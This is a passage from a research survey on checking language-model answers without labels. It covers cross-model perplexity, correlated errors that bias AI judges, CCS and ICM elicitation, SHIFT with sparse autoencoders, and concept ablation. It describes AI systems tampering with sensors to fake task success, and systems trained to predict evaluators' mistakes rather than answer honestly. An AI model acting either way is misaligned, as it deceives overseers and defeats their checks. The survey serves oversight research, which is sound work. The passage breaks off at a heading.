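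The 2,014 errors are not independent, because they come from at most 800 questions and a question that a model always gets wrong counts many times. The study also did not look for the causes, so its results don't distinguish errors a model repeats because it relies on a wrong feature from errors it repeats because it has learned a false fact.

### How surprised is a second model?

If a model gives the same wrong answer however the question is worded, another model might still give a different one. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) presents a way to use this that takes little compute. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. A second model, the verifier, reads the question and the finished answer and calculates the probability it would have given each token in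 the answer, without writing anything itself.

Let p_v(yₜ) be the verifier's probability for token t of an answer with T tokens, given the question and the earlier tokens. The first measure is

cross-model perplexity = exp[−(1/T) Σₜ ln p_v(yₜ)].

It is high when the verifier finds the answer surprising. The second measure is

cross-model entropy = (1/T) Σₜ Hₜ, where Hₜ = −Σ_w p_v(w) ln p_v(w)

and the inner sum runs over every token w that could appear in position t. It is high when the verifier is unsure what should appear there, whatever the first model wrote.

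Suppose a model gives 1942 as the year the United States entered the Second World War, and treat the year as one token. A verifier that assigns 98% to 1941 and 2% to 1942 has a perplexity of 1/0.02 = 50 on 1942 and an entropy of 0.10. A verifier that spreads its probability evenly over 50 years, including 1942, also has a perplexity of 50, but its entropy is 3.9. High perplexity with low entropy therefore means that the verifier puts most of its probability on a different answer.

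Gorbett and Jana tested pairs drawn from seven small models with 270 million to 8 billion parameters. On the scale where 0.5 is chance, cross-model perplexity scored 0.73 on MMLU, compared with 0.60 for the entropy of the first model's own probabilities. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the scores were 0.62 and 0.58. The advantage disappeared on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. When the models had a relevant passage to read, cross-model entropy scored 0.74 against 0.73. Without the passage, the first model's own entropy did best, scoring 0.78 against 0.75 for cross-model perplexity.

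The next table compares the two measures with more expensive methods, on pairs whose accuracy differed by more than five points.

| Method | MMLU | TriviaQA with passage | TriviaQA without | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-model perplexity | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Cross-model entropy | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Verifier answers the question itself, then compare | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
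| Semantic entropy of ten answers from the first model | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.73 |

Letting the verifier answer the question was the best method on three of the four tests, and by a wide margin on mathematics. The two new measures are mainly useful when a team can't do that for every question. Asking the verifier whether the answer was correct scored between 0.51 and 0.60.

The measures fail when the verifier has the same gaps in its knowledge as the model it checks. When Qwen checked Mistral's answers on TriviaQA, where their accuracy differed by only one point, cross-model perplexity scored 0.42, while Mistral's own entropy scored 0.85. The study never used a verifier that was less accurate than the model it checked, so it doesn't show whether a weaker model could check answers beyond human ability.

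### Models that make the same mistakes

Different language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* examined answers from 71 models on one public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong on a question with four options, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice among the wrong options. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

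Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more errors in common. But more accurate models shared more errors even across companies and architectures. This affects automatic marking, because a judge model that would give the same wrong answer as the model it marks will mark that answer correct. In the study, judges systematically overrated models that were less accurate than themselves.

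Random choice is a weak baseline because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Ding used a stricter one that accounted for each model's tendency to prefer certain options. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14 questions and gave the same wrong answer on 10 of them, or 71%, compared with the 38% predicted by the stricter baseline. With the more capable Claude Opus 4.7, the figures were 50% and 27%, but on only 12 questions, too few to rule out chance.

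Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, designed a measure of similarity that allows for accuracy, since two accurate models agree often simply by being right. It is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two models each answer 90% of four-option questions correctly and always give one answer with full confidence. If their errors were independent, they would both be right on 81% of questions and give the same wrong answer on 0.1 × 0.1 / 3 = 0.3%, so chance agreement is 81.3%. If they actually agree on 90%, κ is (0.90 − 0.813)/(1 − 0.813) = 0.46. The full measure uses the models' probabilities instead of single answers. Observed agreement needs no labels, but chance agreement depends on accuracy, so a team has to calculate κ on labelled data.

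Goel and colleagues compared only models from different developers, yet κ still rose with accuracy across 130 models. They also had nine models judge the answers of 39 others without seeing the correct answers. Every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself, even after accounting for the models' accuracy. These results are a good reason not to treat a judge from another company as independent, although they don't prove that similarity caused the higher scores.

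Newer results also show that models tend to make the same errors. According to *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, so on about 14% of the questions the vote was wrong even though some model had the right answer.

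Zhang and colleagues found many shared errors on the financial questions too. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 were both wrong on 282 of the 4,264 items they both answered, and both consistently wrong on 159 of those. If the models had erred independently, they would have shared only about 45 errors.

Two models can share errors without using the same wrong feature, because some questions are harder for everyone. Suppose each model is wrong on 10% of questions, and all the errors fall among the hardest fifth, where each model is wrong half the time. Even if the models err independently on those questions, they are both wrong on 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 5% of all questions, instead of the 1% expected if their errors were independent across all questions. The two causes need different fixes, but in either case the second model misses errors that an independent one would catch.

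### What a second model still adds

A second model can still catch errors it doesn't share, and the financial results allow a rough estimate of how many. If GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 were equally accurate, the 45 shared errors expected among 4,264 items would imply about 440 errors each. They shared 282, so each was right on about 160 of the other's errors, or 36%. Exactly one model was right on about 320 items, or 7% of the total. A bank that withheld or reviewed those items would catch more than a third of the first model's errors. About half of the withheld answers would be wrong, compared with 10% of all answers. Withholding or reviewing items on which the models gave two different wrong answers would catch more errors.

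How much a second model helps depends on which models are paired. Tan and colleagues found that when Qwen2.5-14B repeated a wrong answer every time, Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error in only 9.6% of cases. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies when they judged which of two responses was better. The correlation was 0.07 between a leading model and an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. A weaker model can therefore be a more useful second opinion than another leading one, although it will also disagree more often when the first model is right.

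Adding more models helps only up to a point. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that 15 leading models were all wrong on 16 of 480 questions, or 3.3%. This was far more than the correlations between pairs of models predicted, and the excess remained when the pool contained only one model from each company. A team that measures only how often pairs of models fail together would underestimate how often all the models fail together.

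It is better to choose a second model whose errors differ from the first model's than to choose one for accuracy alone, and the team can measure both on labelled questions. But two models that make different errors on labelled data may still make the same ones on mixed cases in deployment, like the sponge networks that all relied on rock.

Estimating how many errors pass a consistency check also requires labelled data. Zhang and colleagues recommend measuring this on a small labelled sample before using such a check in a new field. If 17 of 300 consistent answers turn out to be wrong, the error rate among consistent answers is probably between 3% and 9%. When nobody can label those answers, the sample has to come from easier questions or more accessible places, and the team needs a reason to believe that the model makes the same kinds of error there.

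## Carrying trust over from tasks people can check

When nobody can label the hard questions, a team can train a model on easy ones and hope that what it learns carries over. Researchers call this easy-to-hard generalisation. The sponge team could train on photographs from shallow water, where a diver can check the labels, then use the model on photographs from deep water.

Unsupervised elicitation uses no human labels. It assumes that a language model has already learned from its training text to represent whether a statement is true, and it searches for answers that are consistent with each other. These methods use consistency to produce answers, rather than to test finished ones as in the last section.

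### From easy questions to hard ones

The evidence on easy-to-hard generalisation is mixed. In 2024 Hase and colleagues found that language models trained on easy questions often did about as well on hard ones as models trained on hard questions. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, got a less encouraging result. They estimated the difficulty of each question in six benchmarks from the answers of thousands of language models, using

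P(model is right) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β)),

where θ is the model's ability and β the question's difficulty. They then split each benchmark into ten levels of difficulty, fine-tuned models on one level at a time and tested them on the others. The gains were mostly limited to neighbouring levels. When the gap was large, accuracy sometimes fell below that of the model before fine-tuning.

The training method may explain part of this. Kordi and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce given answers. In an experiment from *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026), models trained on 802 simpler graph problems improved on harder ones with every method except plain supervised fine-tuning.

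Kordi and colleagues also found that questions people consider hard are often not the ones that models get wrong. For example, the number of reasoning steps correlated with difficulty for models at 0.49 on one set of maths problems and −0.08 on another. So a task beyond human ability may be closer to a model's easy training examples, or further from them, than it looks.

Neither study tested whether the model relied on wrong features. That reliance can make the transfer fail even when the task that is hard for people is no harder for the model. If every sponge in shallow water grows on rock, for example, the model can learn to detect rock instead of sponges even though all the diver's labels are correct.

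### Contrast-consistent search

Instead of relying on labels from elsewhere, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for truth inside the model. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), has four steps:

1. Write each yes-or-no question twice, once with each answer, as in "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
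2. Run a language model on both versions and record its activations, the numbers that one of its layers computes.
3. From each version's activations, subtract the average for all versions with the same ending. This removes the difference between the words "Yes" and "No".
4. Train a probe, a small classifier that turns activations into a probability that the statement is true. If p⁺ and p⁻ are its probabilities for the "Yes" and "No" versions, training minimises the average of

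   [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second stops the probe from assigning 50% to everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a penalty of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

Across five language models and ten datasets, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. When Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, the accuracy of one model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but CCS was still right 83.8% of the time. The method is attractive because it can recover a right answer that the model does not give.

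However, the penalty doesn't determine which of the probe's two answers means "true". Burns and colleagues chose the more accurate reading, which requires labels, though they also describe a way to choose without labels.

A larger problem is that truth isn't the only thing that satisfies these conditions. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that any yes-or-no property of the questions does. Let h be 1 if a question has the property and 0 if it doesn't, and set p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. Then the penalty is

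[h − h]² + min(h, 1 − h)² = 0.

"This photograph shows rock" therefore fits as well as "this photograph shows a sponge". The proof shows that such a probe can exist, but not that training will find it.

Farquhar and colleagues' experiments show that training often does. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. The probes' accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to 50%, and many of them identified the added word perfectly. When the prompt instead included the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes predicted her opinion. (They may only have detected whether the word "positive" or "negative" in her opinion matched the one at the end.)

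In a subtler test, the prompt showed Alice, whose dislike of capitalism led her to answer questions about companies wrongly, answering all other questions correctly. Nearly half of the CCS probes then matched Alice's wrong answers about companies while staying accurate on other topics. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that more consistency rules would help, because a person's mistaken beliefs can be consistent too, and a model that predicts human writing needs to represent many people's beliefs.

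### Internal coherence maximization

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, add a requirement that the labels be predictable from one another. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), gives a set of labelled examples D the score

U(D) = α Σᵢ ln P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all other labelled examples) − I(D).

P is the probability that the language model assigns to label yᵢ for input xᵢ, given the other examples and their labels. I(D) counts contradictions, such as marking two different answers to the same maths problem as correct, and α sets the balance between the two terms. Without I(D), labelling everything "true" could score well, because identical labels are easy to predict.

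Trying every possible set of labels would take too long, so ICM searches step by step:

1. Give random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. Pick an example and give it the label that the model finds most probable given the others.
3. If this creates a contradiction, try the consistent alternatives and keep the best.
4. Accept the change if it raises the score. If it changes the score by a negative amount Δ, accept it with probability e^(Δ/T), where T falls as the search goes on.

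With the paper's settings, the search accepts a change that lowers the score by 5 about 61% of the time at the first step and 2% of the time at the thousandth, so it can escape a poor set of labels early on. Wen and colleagues then fine-tune the model on the labels it produced.

The table gives accuracy in per cent. The comparison labels are the benchmark's own, except for helpfulness and harmlessness, where they come from crowdworkers.

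| Task | ICM | Fine-tuning on comparison labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this maths solution correct? | 77.0 | 78.1 | 67.0 |
| Is this answer true or a common misconception? | 90.9 | 92.0 | 63.0 |
| Which response is more helpful and harmless? | 68.0 | 65.5 | 53.0 |
| Which blog post did a man write? | 79.7 | 80.5 | – |

The last task comes closest to being beyond human ability, because people were right only 60% of the time. Wen and colleagues also used a faster version of ICM to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. Another AI model scored it about as highly on average as an assistant trained with professional human labels. The ICM-trained assistant did better on chat and safety but worse on maths and coding.

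These are strong results, but the tasks all involve concepts that the model had probably learned already. Wen and colleagues also built a task around a concept it had not learned. They labeled whichever of two poems mentioned the sun as the better one, but told the model only to judge which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing, because mentioning the sun was not part of the model's concept of a good poem.

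*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) helps explain this by showing that ICM and several related methods exactly or approximately maximise the joint probability that the pretrained model gives to a set of answers. The model's earlier training therefore determines which labels these methods choose, and it need not favour the true ones.

Suppose 100 political statements can be labelled by whether they are true or by whether they are left-wing. Given the other labels, the model assigns each label a probability of 90% when the labels are for truth and 95% when they are for political leaning. The log probabilities in the score then add up to 100 × ln 0.90 = −10.5 for truth and 100 × ln 0.95 = −5.1 for political leaning. If neither set of labels contains a contradiction, ICM gives a higher score to the labels for political leaning, even if the prompt was about truth.

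Wen and colleagues also found that a model answered more accurately when the examples in its prompt had labels from ICM than when they had equally accurate labels with randomly placed errors. They suspect that ICM's labels better fit the model's own understanding of the task, but they would also fit better if that understanding relied on a wrong feature.

### When something stands out more than truth

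*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested both approaches on data designed to be less favourable to them. Each method could use unlabelled examples of the hard task, labelled examples of an easy one (judging which of two numbers is larger), or both. The language models were the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1.

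The methods included CCS and a similar probe that uses the direction in which the activations vary most, as well as a probe trained only on the easy task. Canavan and colleagues used bootstrapped prompting in place of ICM because it takes less compute. In bootstrapped prompting, the model labels some examples, which then serve as worked examples in the next prompt. Earlier work had found that this produces labels about as accurate as ICM's.

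The first test used pairs of solutions to school maths problems, one right and one wrong. The researchers added a distracting feature to one solution in each pair, chosen at random:

| Added feature | Loss of accuracy for most methods |
|---|---|
| A professor in the prompt agrees with the solution | More than 10 points |
| Extra punctuation | Less than 5 points |
| Past or future tense instead of present | Less than 2 points |

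Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's opinion did the most damage because it stood out most to the model. They did not measure this separately, so it remains a hypothesis, but their other tests support it.

One of these used statements from a fact-checking website, with uncorrelated labels for factual correctness and political leaning. When the prompt asked about political leaning, every method mostly predicted political leaning. When it asked about factual correctness, the predictions of every method except some ensembles still matched the political leaning labels more closely. This was true even of the probe trained on correct labels for an easy task, comparing numbers.

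The result was similar for comments from news sites. When the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, every method except bootstrapped prompting gave answers that matched toxicity about as well as they matched sexual explicitness, or better.

### Unbalanced data and questions without an answer

CCS was designed for data with equal numbers of true and false statements, but a team without labels can't ensure that balance. If every maths solution in the training data is correct, every version ending in "Yes" is true and every version ending in "No" is false, so subtracting the average for each ending may also subtract the signal for truth. CCS became much less accurate on such data. By the same argument, it should also fail when every solution is wrong, but it did at least as well as on balanced data, and Canavan and colleagues could not explain why.

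A more practical test was to recognise malicious sequences of computer commands after training on data that were 99% or 100% safe. No method that used these data scored above 0.75, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The probe trained on number comparisons instead scored 0.87 with the larger model but 0.67 with the smaller one.

The third test mixed maths solutions with political opinions, such as a claim about how the law should treat gun ownership. A good method should give extreme scores to the maths solutions and middling scores to the opinions. Canavan and colleagues measured this with

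relative confidence = ½ × variance of maths scores / variance of all scores,

where both kinds of statement count equally in the total. The result is 100% if every opinion gets the same middling score, and 50% if the scores for opinions and for maths have the same distribution. Some methods scored over 0.8 at telling right maths solutions from wrong ones, but none reached a relative confidence of 60%. A user could not have relied on a confident score to mean that the question had an answer.

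### Ensembles and combined methods

The researchers hoped that truth might be among the features that stand out, even if it doesn't stand out most. They therefore built ensembles of up to 256 probes. One version gives each probe a weight of +1 or −1, depending on whether it agrees with the rest on more than half of the examples. Another gives more weight to probes that do well on the easy task, so a probe that scores 0.9 counts about 20 times as much as one that scores 0.6. They also trained single probes on the CCS penalty and the easy labels together.

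These methods helped in some tests, and ensembles of probes based on the main directions of variation were the exception on the political statements. But none worked reliably across all three challenges. Weighting probes by their performance on the easy task helps only if probes for the wrong feature do badly on that task. If sponges always grow on rock in shallow water, for example, a probe for rock would get as much weight there as a probe for sponges.

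*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposes another remedy, which clusters the activations and subtracts each cluster's average to remove whatever separates the clusters. Canavan and colleagues found it did not appreciably help against the professor's opinion.

The researchers tested only some of the possible methods, on models from 2024. They did not fine-tune the models or let them reason before answering. They also made the test easier for an unsupervised probe by using true labels to decide which direction meant "true", which a team in the field couldn't do.

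### Telling real success from fooled sensors

Besides the model's answer, a team may have sensors that report whether a task succeeded, although the AI system's actions could interfere with them. Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues built four datasets to study this problem in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023). Each contains easy cases, where people can trust every sensor, and harder ones, where all the sensors may report success even though the task failed. The hard cases have no true labels.

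In one dataset, each input is a short computer program that starts with a diamond in a vault. Other parts of the program then try to remove or protect it. Three sensors check the shine of the vault's contents, their hardness, and whether the word "Diamond" appears when the program prints them. In one program, all three sensors are positive even though the diamond is gone, because a rock of the same hardness remains and altered code reports the right shine and the right word.

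"All sensors are positive" is therefore a wrong feature. The diamond is missing in one in five of the hard training cases where all sensors are positive.

The most successful method, probing for evidence of tampering, relies on failed attempts to fool the sensors. If a program fools only one or two of them, the sensors disagree, which is visible without a label. Roger and colleagues first trained a language model to predict the sensor readings. They then trained a probe on the model's activations to distinguish hard cases where the sensors disagreed from easy cases, and applied it to hard cases where every sensor was positive. They hoped that successful tampering would produce activations similar to those from failed tampering.

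They scored each method by how often it ranked a real success above a fake one:

| Dataset | What the method must detect | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Diamonds | Whether the diamond is still there | Four methods beat the simple baselines |
| Stories | Whether an AI in a story really earns its profit target | Three methods beat the baselines, and probing for tampering did best |
| Text properties | Whether a text meets a given condition | Probing for tampering beat the baselines but stayed well below a probe trained on true labels |
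| Program correctness | Whether a program that passes its tests is correct | No method beat the baselines |

Roger and colleagues contradict themselves about their best results. They write in their discussion that, on diamonds and stories, some methods almost matched a probe trained on true labels, but in their results section that none came close. On the stories, some probes trained on the easy cases did worse than chance, meaning they tended to rank fake successes above real ones.

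The two datasets with the weakest results contain no cases where a failed attempt leaves strong evidence, which may explain those results. The datasets were also fixed, so no AI system was learning to avoid the detector. Daniels and colleagues later tested ACE on two of the datasets, as described earlier.

### Why correct feedback may not be enough

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) ask in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* whether better feedback could solve the problem. They call an AI system honest if it always gives the answer that is most probable under its own model of the world. An evaluator rewards each answer that matches the evaluator's own best guess. An evaluation simulator is a system that learns to predict this guess, whether or not it is correct.

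Their first theorem concerns evaluators who make predictable mistakes during training. Suppose a biologist always mistakes thin encrusting sponges for bare rock, and these sponges appear in 5% of the training photographs. A system that gives the true answer earns the reward 95% of the time, while one that predicts the biologist's answer earns it every time. Any system that earns the highest possible reward must therefore be an evaluation simulator. If the biologist's mistakes were random, no system could predict them, and honest answers would still earn the most.

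The second theorem assumes that the evaluator is always right during training but would be wrong somewhere else. "Give the true answer" and "give the evaluator's answer" then earn the same reward on every training example, so a training procedure that selects systems only by their performance may produce a system that does either. The two systems differ only where the evaluator would be wrong, which is also where people most need the answer. The two seabeds example has the same problem, except that here the system may rely on the biologist's opinion instead of the rock.

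The argument assumes that the system and its developers describe the world with the same variables and that every question has a clear meaning. Friedl and colleagues regard these assumptions as simplifications, and dropping them could make the problem harder. The assumption that training does not favour any of the solutions that perform equally well matters more, because real training procedures do favour some, and one procedure might favour honesty. The theorem does not give the probability that training produces a simulator, so an honest system remains possible, but good performance in training would not show that a team had an honest system.

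The result also allows for feedback that depends on more than the system's answers. Friedl and colleagues suggest getting this feedback from methods that inspect a model's internals. Better instruments can also let people check what they previously could not. For example, astronomers inferred Neptune's existence from the orbit of Uranus before Johann Galle observed the planet through a telescope in 1846.

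### Why these failures can stay silent

A probe that has found political leaning instead of truth can have a CCS penalty close to zero. ICM's labels can be free of contradictions and easy to predict from one another even when they all track the wrong concept. A failing method can also give confident answers, and it may have done well on public benchmarks, where truth happened to stand out. Canavan and colleagues noticed the failures only because they had the true labels for their test data. They warn that if a team used such a method to detect AI systems breaking the law in ways people wouldn't notice, the method's failure could stay hidden until it caused a catastrophe.

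A team can test for part of this danger without knowing any true answers. Like Farquhar and colleagues, it can add an irrelevant feature to randomly chosen unlabelled examples and see whether the method's answers follow it. If they do, the team has good reason not to trust the method, but a method that passes may still follow a feature the team didn't think to add. For example, a team that had tried only extra punctuation on the maths problems would have seen little effect and might have approved methods that a professor's opinion could mislead.

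## Looking inside the model for the features it uses

Suppose the sponge team has two networks that give the same answer to every photograph from the old sites, although one relies on the outline and the other on the rock. The team can't tell from those answers which network to deploy, but it can inspect the calculations that produced them, which differ between the two networks.

Samuel Marks posed this in 2024 as the problem of discriminating behaviourally identical classifiers. Two classifiers C₁ and C₂ are behaviourally identical on a set of inputs if C₁(x) = C₂(x) for every input x in the set. The task is to work out which will be more accurate on the full range of inputs, without any labelled input on which they differ. In the hard version, the team has only task inputs on which the classifiers agree. In the relaxed version, it also has unlabelled inputs on which they differ. The sponge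 team faces the hard version until it photographs the new site, and the relaxed version afterwards. Both versions allow general data from elsewhere, such as a language model's training text.

### How SHIFT works

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, proposed a method for the hard version. They call it SHIFT, for sparse human-interpretable feature trimming, and it has four steps:

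1. Split the activations into parts that a person can understand. A single number inside a network often responds to many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild the first one's activations x from a small number of building blocks at a time:

   x = Σᵢ fᵢ(x) vᵢ + b + ε(x).

   Each direction vᵢ is an internal feature, and fᵢ(x) measures how active it is on this input, which is zero for most features. The constant b is the same for every input, and ε(x) is the part that the autoencoder fails to rebuild.
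2. Find the internal features that drive the classifier. The effect of feature i is

   m(x with fᵢ set to 0) − m(x), where m = −ln(probability the classifier gives to the right label).

Calculating this separately for every feature would take too long, so SHIFT estimates the effects from gradients, which measure how much m changes when a feature changes slightly.
3. A person looks at the texts that most activate each of these features and the words it makes more or less likely, then judges whether the feature is relevant to the task.
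4. SHIFT sets the irrelevant features to zero and optionally retrains the classifier on the original labelled data with them still removed.

Suppose a rock feature has an activity of 2.0 in one photograph, and each unit of activity adds 0.4 to the log probability of the correct label. Removing the feature would then raise m by about 0.8 and lower a probability of 90% to about 40%. A team that only wants to detect reliance on a wrong feature can stop after the third step.

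### Professors and nurses

Marks and colleagues tested SHIFT on short professional biographies from the Bias in Bios dataset. They trained a classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model, to distinguish professors from nurses. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so gender predicted the label perfectly.

The researchers found 67 internal features that drove the classifier and judged 55 irrelevant to profession, some because they promoted words associated with women. They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. The table gives the percentage of answers that matched the person's profession and the percentage that matched their gender. The last column gives the accuracy on profession for the worst-performing of the four groups.

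| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| After removing 55 features | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| After removing them and retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

The original classifier had mostly learned gender. SHIFT removed almost all of this reliance without any labelled biographies of male nurses or female professors. Using gender labels to choose the 55 features also gave 88.5% on profession, but only 62.9% in the worst group, so the researchers' judgment was at least as good as the labels. The list of features matters more for detection, because if 55 of the 67 features behind a profession classifier concern something else, its owner has good reason to distrust it before using it on a male nurse's biography.

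One objection is that the researchers named the features using the Pile, a large collection of general text that presumably includes male nurses and female professors. If so, they had unlabelled mixed cases, and the experiment was closer to the relaxed version of the problem. Marks replied that the training biographies would have served about as well. Some of the features respond only to female pronouns, which a person could also see from the biographies. The biographies can't rule out a feature that responds to female pronouns only when they refer to a nurse, but Marks considers that far-fetched. He accepts that ruling out such alternatives could be harder for larger models and subtler behaviour.

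The reply is convincing for pronouns, because a person can see which word activates the feature. It is less convincing for the sponge team, whose old photographs show the outline and the rock together or not at all. The autoencoder may also fail to separate them. In simulations in *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), when features tended to occur together, autoencoders mixed them into one another's directions. A feature that the team called "rock" might then partly represent the outline, and removing it would damage the model's representation of both. The team would do better to train the autoencoder on varied photographs from many places, including the unlabelled ones from the new site.

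### Later tests of SHIFT

The biographies turned out to be an easy test. A 2025 replication, *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes*, found that ten of the 55 features accounted for much of the effect of removing them all. These ten come from the very start of the model, where it has only looked up individual words. Removing them alone gave 85.6% accuracy on profession and 72.3% in the worst group, compared with 84% and 58.5% when only the other 45 were removed.

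An even simpler method was to delete pronouns and gendered titles from the biographies and train a new classifier on what was left. This gave 93.7% accuracy overall and 89.2% in the worst group, about the same as SHIFT with retraining. The experiment therefore doesn't show that SHIFT can isolate anything more abstract than a set of words. But deleting gendered words requires knowing that gender is the problem, whereas SHIFT can reveal a cue that nobody suspected.

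Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, replaced the human judge with a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They also added a larger model, Gemma-2-2B, and a second dataset, of Amazon reviews. Their score is the share of the possible improvement that removing features achieves:

(accuracy after removal − original accuracy) / (accuracy with balanced training − original accuracy).

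For the biographies in the table above, this is (88.5 − 61.9)/(93.0 − 61.9) = 86%. The method removed unwanted cues from both models, but the judge agreed only moderately with human ratings (0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The judge tended to overlook features related to the concept.

*SAEBench* (2025), a standard set of tests for sparse autoencoders, includes a version of this test. It uses a classifier trained to recognise the unwanted cue to choose which features to remove. This makes the test easy to run, but the tester has to know the cue and have labels for it, so a good score is little evidence that the autoencoder would help find an unknown cue.

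Chanin (2026) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* that the score was also a poor measure of an autoencoder's quality. He built artificial activations from known features and tested 35 trained autoencoders on them, along with a perfect one that contained the true features. When the test removed ten features, 11 of the trained autoencoders scored higher than the perfect one. When it removed 500, better autoencoders tended to score lower (correlation −0.64). On a real language model, the ten-feature score fell for two of four autoencoders as their training continued. Chanin advises against using this test at all.

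### Doubts about the internal features

Chanin summarises several other studies in which sparse autoencoders did worse than simpler tools. Kantamneni and colleagues found that classifiers built on autoencoder features did worse than plain logistic regression when data were scarce, when labels were noisy and under covariate shift. Wu and colleagues found that prompting a language model changed its behaviour more effectively than adjusting autoencoder features. A team at Google DeepMind had similar results on a safety-related task in 2025 and made research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

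These results matter less for the sponge team than they seem to, because someone has to name the concept before using the simpler tools. Once the biologist suspects rock, a classifier trained on photographs labelled "rock" and "sand" would probably detect it in the activations more reliably than an autoencoder. The autoencoder is useful earlier, before anyone suspects a particular concept.

When Paulo and Belrose retrained the same autoencoder from a different random start, only about 30% of the features recurred. A list without a rock feature is therefore weak evidence that the network ignores rock, because a second autoencoder might produce a rock feature. A cue can also be hidden in the part of the activations that an autoencoder fails to rebuild, which accounted for 1–15% of the variation in experiments by Marks and colleagues.

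The names given to features can also be wrong. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) treats each description of a feature as a hypothesis that needs its own test. If the sponge team calls a feature "rock", it should check whether the feature responds to bare rock and stays inactive for a rock-coloured sponge on sand. Even if the name is right, the network may not use the feature to answer.

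A common test of whether a network uses a feature copies part of the activations from one input into another and checks whether the answer changes. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* that methods which search for the best part to copy can find a feature the model doesn't use. In an invented example, a network stores two numbers, r and s. The number r is 1 for rock and −1 for sand, but only s affects the answer. If the search picks the combination r + s, copying it from a photograph of rock into one of sand raises both r and s by 1. The answer may then change, making the network appear to rely on rock. Sutter and colleagues found such false features in tests on grammar and two-digit addition. SHIFT doesn't search for a combination like this, but the result is a good reason to confirm any suspected cue by editing the input.

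### Blocking a feature during training

SHIFT removes wrong features after the classifier has learned to use them, whereas concept ablation fine-tuning (Casademunt et al., 2025) blocks them during training, so the model has to learn to use other features. Casademunt and colleagues first used it on multiple-choice questions with a misleading cue, and later when training models on insecure computer code, which can make them harmful in unrelated ways. Models trained with this method still learned to write insecure code but were up to ten times less misaligned than models trained normally.

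Mu and Chen (2026), in *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable*, use a similar method on hospital discharge notes to predict which patients will die within 30 days. Such a model can learn from templates and standard phrases that reflect how a hospital writes its notes. A language model labels each internal feature as clinical or as an artefact of the notes. During training, the method replaces the activations h at each word with

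h − Σⱼ zⱼ vⱼ,

where the sum runs over the artefact features, zⱼ is the activity of feature j and vⱼ is its direction. Everything else passes through unchanged, including whatever the autoencoder can't rebuild.

This improved predictions compared with ordinary fine-tuning of the same models. Mu and Chen also list the clinical features behind each prediction, using a gradient estimate like SHIFT's. On 30 notes, the estimate's ranking of features correlated at 0.976 with the ranking from removing each feature in turn, so the estimate seems reliable here. But the test patients came from the same database as the training patients, so the result doesn't show how the model would do in a hospital with different templates.

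### Confidence that rises too early

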